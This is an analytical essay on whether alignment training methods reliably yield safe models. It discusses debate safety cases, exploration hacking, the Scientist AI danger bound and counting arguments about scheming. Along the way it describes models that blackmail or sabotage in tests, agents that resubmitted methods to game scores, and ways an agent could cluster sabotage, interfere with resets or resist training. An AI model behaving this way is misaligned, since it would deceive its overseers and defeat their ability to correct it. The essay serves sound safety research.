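Other recent experiments vary the recipe instead of the seed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three training runs. One model received extra training on 230,000 documents from the "positive" half of a dataset about AI behaviour, one received the same number from the "negative" half, and one received neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the difference. This is a sensible way to look for a large effect, but with only one run for each condition, researchers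 can't tell a small effect from the ordinary variation between seeds.

Changes to the recipe can matter a great deal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Their tests gave a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets, measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

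| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with responses that discuss the ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final step in which Claude rewrites each response | 19% |

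The phrase "training on ethical advice" could describe both of the last two rows, but leaving out one step raised the rate 19-fold. A class-level claim about alignment training must therefore describe the data recipe exactly, including how the developer produced the data. If a supplier changes the model that writes the training examples, earlier evidence about the method may no longer apply.

The choice of test matters too. Training directly on situations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not in separate audits that covered other situations. Training on the advice data reduced misbehaviour in both. Repeating the first method with 100 seeds and checking every model on the same test could have given a precise but misleadingly low estimate of misbehaviour.

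Developers usually add further stages of training, so Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefits would last. They trained three of four versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They then trained all four by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, in situations designed to teach harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is useful evidence that the method's benefits can last through a later stage of training, though that stage was also meant to make the models safer. Reinforcement learning that mistakenly rewards bad behaviour would be a harder test.

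### Do alignment methods work on other models?

The broadest recent evidence comes from AI agents that search for alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and used the scores to guide their next attempts. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use the test data.

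For all ten problems, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the methods improved those models too. In longer simulated conversations, the methods reduced the problem behaviour in almost every comparison.

These results are encouraging because each larger model required a new training run from a different starting point. If the original success had depended on a lucky seed, it probably would not have carried over so consistently. But ten successes are a small sample. Even if the ten problems were chosen at random from all those that matter, the zero-failure calculation would only rule out a failure rate above 26%. The sample was also limited to problems that researchers already knew how to measure.

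The search favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues note that each winning method's score is probably too high because the method was the best of roughly 150. By contrast, they trained models with three seeds for each of the 30 ideas human researchers proposed. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these resubmissions became a reported result, but a developer who rewards high scores should expect people to do this as well.

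In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This shows that such methods can work on a very capable model. But the audit covered the same ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the experiment doesn't establish how reliably the best recipe would work if someone ran it again.

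### Can small runs stand in for a full-scale one?

Small runs make it practical to test many models produced by the same training method. At half an hour each, 299 runs would take just over six days on one graphics processor. If the tests could reliably detect a dangerous model and found none, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs produce one. But this claim would apply only to the small-scale method. Luo and Barber describe a similar trade-off. Dividing a fixed amount of data into smaller training sets allows more runs but usually produces worse models, so the testers learn more about a method they don't intend to use.

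To apply the result at full scale, the developer has to assume that the relevant behaviour changes predictably with size. Chen and colleagues' results support this for known problems and modest increases in size. For deception, the smaller model had about two billion parameters and the larger was 4.5 times that size. That increase is small compared with the gap between a half-hour experiment and the training of a leading commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every main Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

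Some failures would not appear when training small models. The only two unstable runs in van der Wal and colleagues' study were at the largest model size, so testing only the smaller models would have missed them. A small model may also be unable to recognise a test or carry out a complicated deception. If so, its good behaviour shows only that it lacks the ability, and the same training method could give a different result in a model that has it.

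Small training runs are more useful for rejecting methods, and for measuring how sensitive they are to seeds and details of the data, than for showing that a method is safe. They can also support predictions about larger runs. A developer could train many small models, several medium-sized ones and a few large ones, and write down the expected test results before each increase in size. A series of accurate predictions would be better evidence than the small runs alone, although the predictions could still miss a behaviour that first appears at full scale.

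Predictions about failures that develop slowly will be the hardest to check. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A half-hour experiment could miss such a failure every time, and few developers could afford to repeat the long runs 299 times.

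## What does an argument from training incentives establish?

Developers can reason about which behaviour the training rewards instead of repeating training runs. If it rewards only good behaviour, and the model has learned to score highly, the model behaves well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*.

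Let S(f) be model f's training score, S* the best possible score, α a small shortfall and f₀ the model that came out of the run. The argument has two premises:

- **A theorem:** for every model f, if S(f) ≥ S* − α, then R(f) ≤ ε′
- **A fact about this run:** S(f₀) ≥ S* − α

It follows that R(f₀) ≤ ε′. The theorem covers every high-scoring model, whatever data or seed produced it, but not every model the method could produce, because a run can fail and yield a low-scoring one. Only evidence from the run itself can show that f₀ scores high.

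Gross and colleagues' compact proofs have the same two halves, but anyone could get the second half by running a calculation on the finished model. It is much harder to show that a large model has learned to do nearly as well as possible. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* presents arguing from training incentives as a middle ground between testing a model and fully proving how it behaves.

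### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, apply the argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send the agent a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results that people can't easily check.

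To make the agent honest, the developers train it by *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, the opponent disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the software.

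The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could score much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong at most a share ε′ of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

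Claim 2 supplies the theorem and claim 1 the fact about this run.

### Why should honesty win?

In simple forms of debate, it may not. Irving, a co-author of both papers, told 80,000 Hours how the problem appeared in experiments with people. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, then challenge the opponent to point it out.

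Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

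In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until a judge can settle the matter. Nobody has to find the flaw in the argument. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she got the direction right.

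Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, and she gains very little.

The protocol also rejects some honest arguments, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. An honest Alice needs an argument that is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρp of changing. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support it, one wrong supporting study is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. When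 the only available argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

### The theorem behind claim 2

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. (Their ε is a tolerance chosen for the proof, not the safety case's limit.) If the debate goes d levels deep, let

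P = 1/ρ^(d+1)

The proof compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn:

- An honest Alice can earn at least (1 − 2ε)P on average. The 2ε allows for questions on which Alice can't answer every subclaim or has no stable argument.
- If Alice is wrong on a share γ of questions, a capable Bob can limit Alice's average payoff to (1 − γ)P + εP.
- In an approximate equilibrium, each debater is within εP of the best payoff available.

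The two debaters' shortfalls total less than 2εP, so a dishonest Alice's payoff can be only slightly below the honest one. Combining the three statements gives γ < 5ε.

These conditions are very demanding. To guarantee an error rate below 5% with ρ = 4 and five levels, ε must be 1%, and P is 1/4,096. The proof then requires that all but about two questions in a million have a stable argument, and that Alice can answer all the subclaims just as often. Each debater must also be within about 0.0000024 of its best payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound on how much computation Bob needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the protocol suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

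When a proof covers a whole class of models, a mistake in it removes the assurance for all of them. An early version of this proof defined stability wrongly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error. The corrected version dates from July 2026, more than a year after the safety case that relied on the protocol.

Even a correct proof establishes only that the agent agrees with its judges. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process too large to carry out, which would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge, or a simulation of one, about each. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but we need other evidence that those answers are true. The process could give wrong answers if a debater used one word in different senses in two branches of the argument, or if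 the judges shared a bias.

Recent experiments suggest that judges are a weakness. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. The safety case also relies on AI simulations of human judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the two respond differently. A simulated judge that matches people's verdicts on simple questions may therefore still not learn from a debate as they do.

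### Did this run reach the equilibrium?

Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts. A proof can show that debaters with realistic computing power could reach an equilibrium. Developers can see that training has settled when the scores stop improving. The third part is to show that training settled on a global equilibrium, not just a local one that small changes can't improve.

When the score curve goes flat, the debaters may have run out of better strategies, or there may be better strategies they have never tried. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce something the model never does. A model could therefore steer its own training by avoiding certain behavior, which is called *exploration hacking*. If Bob knows strong counterarguments to Alice's false answers but never uses them, those answers keep winning, and the scores level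 off as they would between honest debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since it should fall below a known threshold if Alice can't produce stable arguments and answer the subclaims. The check works only if Bob plays well, because a high payoff against a weak Bob is poor evidence of honesty. Irving makes a similar point about the board game Go, where a program trained against a fixed, weak opponent picks up bad habits and then loses heavily to a strong one.

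The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One proposal is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, the original training had not reached an equilibrium. If it doesn't fall, that is mildly reassuring, but a Bob that held back before could do so again. Another proposal is to take many samples from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate what the debaters should have found.

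Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and they expect it to require new ways of examining a model's internals. They do see one advantage over looking for "scheming" directly, because it is fairly clear what it means for a model to miss out on reward, while scheming is hard to define.

The concern now has some empirical support. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately built to resist reinforcement learning could do so, although simple forms of the behaviour were detectable.

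### How much harm can a small error rate do?

Even an agent that was honest in training may meet unfamiliar questions in use, or behave differently once training stops. In claim 3, Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training the agent for as long as it is in use. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. This leaves no single finished model to certify, and the assurance depends on the training process continuing to work.

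For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that successful sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent could take before the next reset. Whether this argument works depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average session contains ten bad actions. If errors were independent, a session with 50 would be practically impossible. But an agent that chose when to err could put 50 in one session and none in the next four, with the same average.

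By Markov's inequality, developers would need an error rate of 0.005% to keep the chance of such a session below one in 1,000, unless they had separate evidence that errors don't cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to spread sabotage over several sessions, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

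Honest answers can also do harm. A paper could contain only true statements and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules honestly may still reveal information they shouldn't.

Claims 3 and 4 both fail if a single action can be disastrous, because retraining afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that this is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They see the safety case as most useful for early systems working under tight restrictions, perhaps on alignment research.

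### How strong is the argument now?

Buhl and colleagues' own verdict in 2025 was that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Since then, the mathematics behind claim 2 has improved considerably. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each.
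2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to it.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

If Alice's answer to the current question is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim that Alice also got wrong. A debate of d rounds therefore exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates are enough for a 95% chance of exposing it. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

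The earlier theorem limits errors on average over questions and assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy. The new one applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. It should make claim 1 easier to support, especially because Bob's part is now a fixed calculation that training may not need to teach.

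The result holds for any strategy Alice might use, so developers could also do without claim 1. If they ran 3,100 debates about one answer and accepted it only if Alice won them all, a wrong answer would have at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however Alice had been trained. Debate would then statistically check individual outputs, as in a Seldonian algorithm, rather than serve as an argument about incentives. The developers would still need reliable judges and a sound rule for combining subclaims, and running so many debates might be worthwhile only for important answers.

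Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol whose only information about human judgement comes from human verdicts needs a number of verdicts roughly proportional to ρ^d. Better debate rules alone therefore can't make it possible to check highly unstable arguments with only a few verdicts.

Researchers have made less progress on showing that a particular training run reached equilibrium. When the safety case was still a draft, Pfau said that researchers were "pretty far" from having training algorithms that come with evidence against exploration hacking. In June 2026 Irving said that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution, and that nobody could prove, even in a toy model of superintelligence, that such methods of supervision would work. Li and colleagues' later proof covers only stable arguments with reliable judges. Irving also said that current models can sustain only a few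 turns of debate before their accuracy declines, so researchers can learn little from today's experiments about the long debates in the theory.

### Training stories

An asymptotic guarantee covers a model's behavior but not the reasons for it. Suppose one agent answers honestly because it aims to be honest, and another because honesty wins debates. They score equally well, so claim 2 doesn't distinguish between them, but they might behave very differently when no debate will follow. Buhl and colleagues address this by making sure that a debate always follows.

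Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that developers address the difference by writing a *training story*. Its *training goal* describes the model they want, including roughly how it should work inside. Its *training rationale* explains why their method should produce that model rather than another that performs equally well. For the research agent, a developer would have to say which of the two honest agents training should produce, and what in the data or objective favours it.

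A training story is a prediction about the models a method will produce, so it can guide how a developer inspects the one that comes out. If interpretability tools show that the model works differently than predicted, the developer can stop training. The story itself is not evidence, because it could be detailed and coherent but still wrong, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to go as planned. It is most useful for exposing gaps, since a developer who can't explain why training would favour one kind of model over the other has no grounds for assuming that it will.

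### Should one plausible failure be enough to reject a method?

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, sets a much stricter standard. He looks for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between devising an algorithm and devising a way for it to fail. If he can fill in the details of a failure without contradicting anything known, he changes the algorithm or its assumptions. The algorithms must also be competitive, since developers are unlikely to use a safe method that produces much worse models.

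An assurance that covers every model a training method could produce requires the method to work for every seed and data sample, and under every plausible answer to open questions about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. The debate safety case doesn't yet meet this standard, because exploration hacking is a plausible failure and no known technique rules it out.

The case for such strictness is that most alignment methods depend on facts about neural networks that may not hold for future models. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, and waiting for a powerful model to fail could be disastrous. The method is also fast, because a researcher can find a fatal flaw in an afternoon without training anything. For example, once researchers had seen obfuscated arguments win in Barnes's experiments, the case of factoring large numbers was enough to show that the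 problem wasn't limited to those debaters or to physics.

On the other hand, the standard may be impossible to meet, and it could reject methods that would work. Engineers rely on measured facts about steel and traffic to design bridges, rather than designing for every load anyone can imagine, and an alignment method could reasonably rely on measured facts about training. The standard also depends on what counts as plausible. Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, which makes methods easy to reject and hard to approve. Even a method that meets the standard isn't guaranteed to work, because researchers may have missed a failure, just as those who devised the debate theorem initially missed the error in it.

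These objections are strongest when a developer is deciding whether to use a particular model. A standard that rejects every current method can't help the developer choose the least dangerous one, and it doesn't count making a failure less likely as an improvement. It works better for choosing research problems, where a researcher who rejects a promising idea loses some time but can try another. A developer who has to decide before any method meets the standard would need some way to estimate how often training produces a dangerous model.

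## Can dangerous models be shown to be rare among those training could produce?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an upper limit on the dangerous-model probability for one kind of AI system:

dangerous-model probability ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is how common dangerous models are among untrained models with similar scores, and C_bad is how many times more common training can make them. If the product of the two is small, a developer can know before a training run that it is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. The proof is simple and correct, but nobody has measured either number, and a well-known argument of the same kind reaches the opposite conclusion.

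### An AI that only predicts

The bound is part of the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the aim as high intelligence with limited goals and limited means of acting on the world. The design's central component is a *Predictor*, which takes a question and returns a probability.

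Bengio and colleagues think language models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they learn to imitate human text. The Predictor's training data therefore separates facts from claims. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat enters the data as "this page stated that the Earth is flat", which is true, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. The ideal Predictor would give the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of starting assumptions and all the data. A Predictor's loss is zero if it matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise.

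The Predictor is surrounded by guardrail software, for which the designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of H, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the software withholds the answer. Because the software relies on the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers, it could release harmful ones if the Predictor underestimated the harm.

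A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe:

logit P(H, if people use the guarded Predictor) − logit P(H, if it never answers) > A_safe

Here logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a limit of 0.7 would let the Predictor roughly double the odds of harm. P is the ideal posterior, which can be wrong, so a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm that nobody could have foreseen from the data.

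### From untrained Predictors to trained ones

Training starts from random weights, which define a distribution over Predictors before any training. Nearly all of them are useless. Training makes accurate ones vastly more common, and a fair comparison has to exclude that effect. Bengio and colleagues therefore group Predictors into narrow ranges of loss, called *loss bands*, and look at the share of each band that is dangerous.

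- **R_shell** is the largest dangerous share in any band before training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band, at any step.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Loss band | Trained Predictors that end up here | Dangerous before training (per million) | Increase | Dangerous after training (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
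| Middle | 30% | 1 | 20 times | 20 |
| Low | 60% | 0.5 | 100 times | 50 |

R_shell is one in a million, from the middle band, and C_bad is 100, from the low band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most 100 × 1 = 100 per million. The average over the bands can't exceed that either, which proves that the probability of a dangerous model is at most one in 10,000. The true figure in this example is lower, about 36 in a million, because the formula combines the worst numbers from two different bands.

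With the same R_shell, a C_bad of 100,000 would raise the limit to 10%, and a C_bad of a million would raise it to 100%, which would rule out nothing.

The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, so it can hold even if training always produces a dangerous Predictor. If one untrained Predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, for example, C_bad is then a million. The bound is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. C_bad also can't be less than 1, because it has to cover the moment before training has changed anything. The formula therefore doesn't account for training making dangerous Predictors rarer.

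### Why might C_bad be small?

Training that rewarded a Predictor for what happened after people used its answers would favour Predictors that steer events. For example, a confident public forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on that bank, so a Predictor could improve its record on bank failures by causing them.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. Developers have to choose between versions using data fixed beforehand. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on its doing so.

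Formally, consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition on training. It covers every relabelling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the starting assumptions. For each σ, a training step from Predictor Q to Predictor Q′ must be exactly as likely as the step from σQ to σQ′. A training process that favoured one of two equally likely futures would violate this condition.

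In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down is an allowed relabelling. If a consequence-invariant Predictor pushes the number up when it is at 5, it must push it down equally hard at −5. It can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because that would take an upward push at both 5 and −5. But it could steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that the protection's strength depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, which they don't analyse.

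Consequence-invariance removes the obvious reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but training could still favour them by accident. For example, they might happen to lie where the training algorithm tends to end up. Bengio and colleagues expect any such effect to be modest, because the algorithm would have to respond to some feature that happens to distinguish a tiny group of dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a value for C_bad.

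The requirement is also difficult to test or certify from a Predictor's behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. Auditors could check the training code for rewards based on consequences, but exactly how the informal rule against such rewards relates to the formal symmetry is an open question. Developers might also break the rule without changing the code. If a company withdrew a Predictor because its answers had done harm, then trained replacements until one had a better record, the company would be selecting a Predictor based on real-world outcomes.

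### Why might R_shell be small?

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that take many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. This might require the Predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

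0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

Bengio and colleagues offer this estimate only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A neural network uses many of the same weights for every question, so one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had such a fault, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code shows that errors across many topics can have a common cause.

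The paper partly answers this by requiring the training loss to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. A fault that affects many of these questions then raises the loss and moves the Predictor into a worse band. This helps if training reliably reaches the better bands, but R_shell is the largest share in any band, including the worse ones. An appendix gives a bound that treats each band separately. According to the appendix, dangerous Predictors could also be much more common than the simple geometry suggests if they need a kind of error that varies a lot within a band.

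### What has the paper proved?

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The dangerous-model probability is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| C_bad is finite, and training reaches only Predictors that the starting distribution covers | Assumed |
| The ideal posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Required of the developer |
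| R_shell is small | Argued to be plausible |
| C_bad is small | Argued to be plausible |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Those conditions include the two plausibility arguments, on which the claim depends almost entirely.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that needs neither number, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, which developers never reach. As computation grows, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in that limit.

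The guarantee covers hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, people misusing accurate predictions, interactions between several Predictors, or data that someone has selected to make the posterior itself harmful. The paper also sets requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm for doing so.

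The safety case excludes larger systems built around the Predictor, which need their own, and this exclusion may matter most in practice. A reader of an earlier Scientist AI paper, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A model that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if a program plays whichever move the model rates highest, the two together are a chess-playing agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing the Predictor can be an agent, and require any selection outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited rules.

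### Could most models that score well be schemers?

The claim that R_shell is small is a *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form, in which a draw from a space will probably be an X if the space contains many more Xs than Ys and nothing strongly favours Ys. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so training is unlikely to find one by accident.

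The best-known counting argument in AI safety concludes that dangerous models are the common ones. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether models will *scheme*, meaning perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that behaves well because it has the intended goal needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now would help it pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well.

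Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes the point with a religious analogy. Christ wants what God wants, and there is essentially one way to do that. Martin Luther follows the Bible, and there are several ways to interpret it. Blaise Pascal obeys out of self-interest, and there are a huge number of possible Pascals because a Pascal can care about anything.

Carlsmith relies on a weaker version. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He estimates about a 25% chance that a goal-directed, slightly superhuman model that understands its own situation would scheme if developers trained it by standard methods on varied, long-term tasks.

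That 25% expresses one person's uncertainty, whereas C_bad × R_shell is an upper bound on how often runs of a single method go wrong. The 25% is consistent with a quarter of runs producing schemers, and also with a 25% chance that every run does. Retraining could help only in the first case. Hubinger's talk makes a similar distinction between cases where small differences between runs change the kind of model that results and cases where they don't. It considers both because researchers understand so little about what training favours.

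### Does the same argument predict that networks can't learn?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that similar reasoning would show that neural networks only memorise their training data. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and a function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost none of these functions can add. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new problems, yet real networks learn to solve them.

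Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. A network from ordinary training scored 98.5% on new examples, even though bad networks were often close by in the space of possible weights.

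Belrose and Pope object to relying on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them, because the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Applied to a die, the rule gives a one in six chance of landing on four if you count faces, but one in two if you count "four" and "not four". They also doubt that a trained network has a separate slot that could hold one goal as easily as another. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

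This is a strong objection to counting without a justified distribution, but success on new examples is weak evidence against scheming. A network that memorises fails on new problems, so success on them shows that training didn't produce such a network. A schemer would also succeed on them if it thought that doing so served its plan.

In the discussion of the essay, one critic of counting arguments cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels fixed this, which suggests that a little varied data can be enough to teach the intended goal. But that agent was far too simple to scheme, whereas one that understood its training could go for the coin in every level, whatever its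 goal was.

### Functions, programs or weights?

Hubinger's answer to Belrose and Pope was that they had counted the wrong things. Training chooses weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model is a program of exactly 100 bits:

- A program that adds properly needs 20 bits. The other 80 have no effect, so there are 2^80 such programs, all with the same behaviour.
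- A program that memorises needs 60 bits to store the training answers. The other 40 determine what it does on new problems, so there are 2^40 such programs, all with different behaviour.

Solutions that memorise outnumber solutions that add by about a trillion to one if you count functions, but the ratio is reversed if you count programs. You can therefore use a counting argument to predict that networks learn general rules, as long as you count programs.

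It might still predict scheming. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes ten bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so it doesn't need those bits, and schemers outnumber honest models by about 1,000 to one. But if scheming also takes 30 bits of extra machinery to recognise training and hide the goal, honest models outnumber schemers by about a million to one. In the same discussion, a defender of counting arguments replied that a very capable AI would already have this machinery for other purposes. The defender conceded that deception also takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the lie.

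Belrose rejects program length as a guide to neural networks. She thinks the relevant distribution is the distribution over functions that random starting weights produce, and mathematicians can describe this distribution for very wide networks. Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of distribution to define R_shell. In their terms, the scheming argument is that the dangerous share is large in the bands where training ends up.

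Both claims could be true, because they concern different training methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a schemer that behaves perfectly during training earns the same reward as an honest model, so the two fall in the same band. In the Scientist AI design, the loss covers the questions about harm that the guardrail uses, so a Predictor can't lie about them without raising its loss. That difference favours the Scientist AI, but it is smaller in practice because training samples only some of the possible questions. If a Predictor lied only on the others, its true loss would be higher than the loss the developers could measure.

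R_shell also depends on where training starts. The Scientist AI Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model. If a developer started from one to save money, the starting distribution would consist of models that had already learned to imitate people, and an R_shell estimated for random weights would no longer apply.

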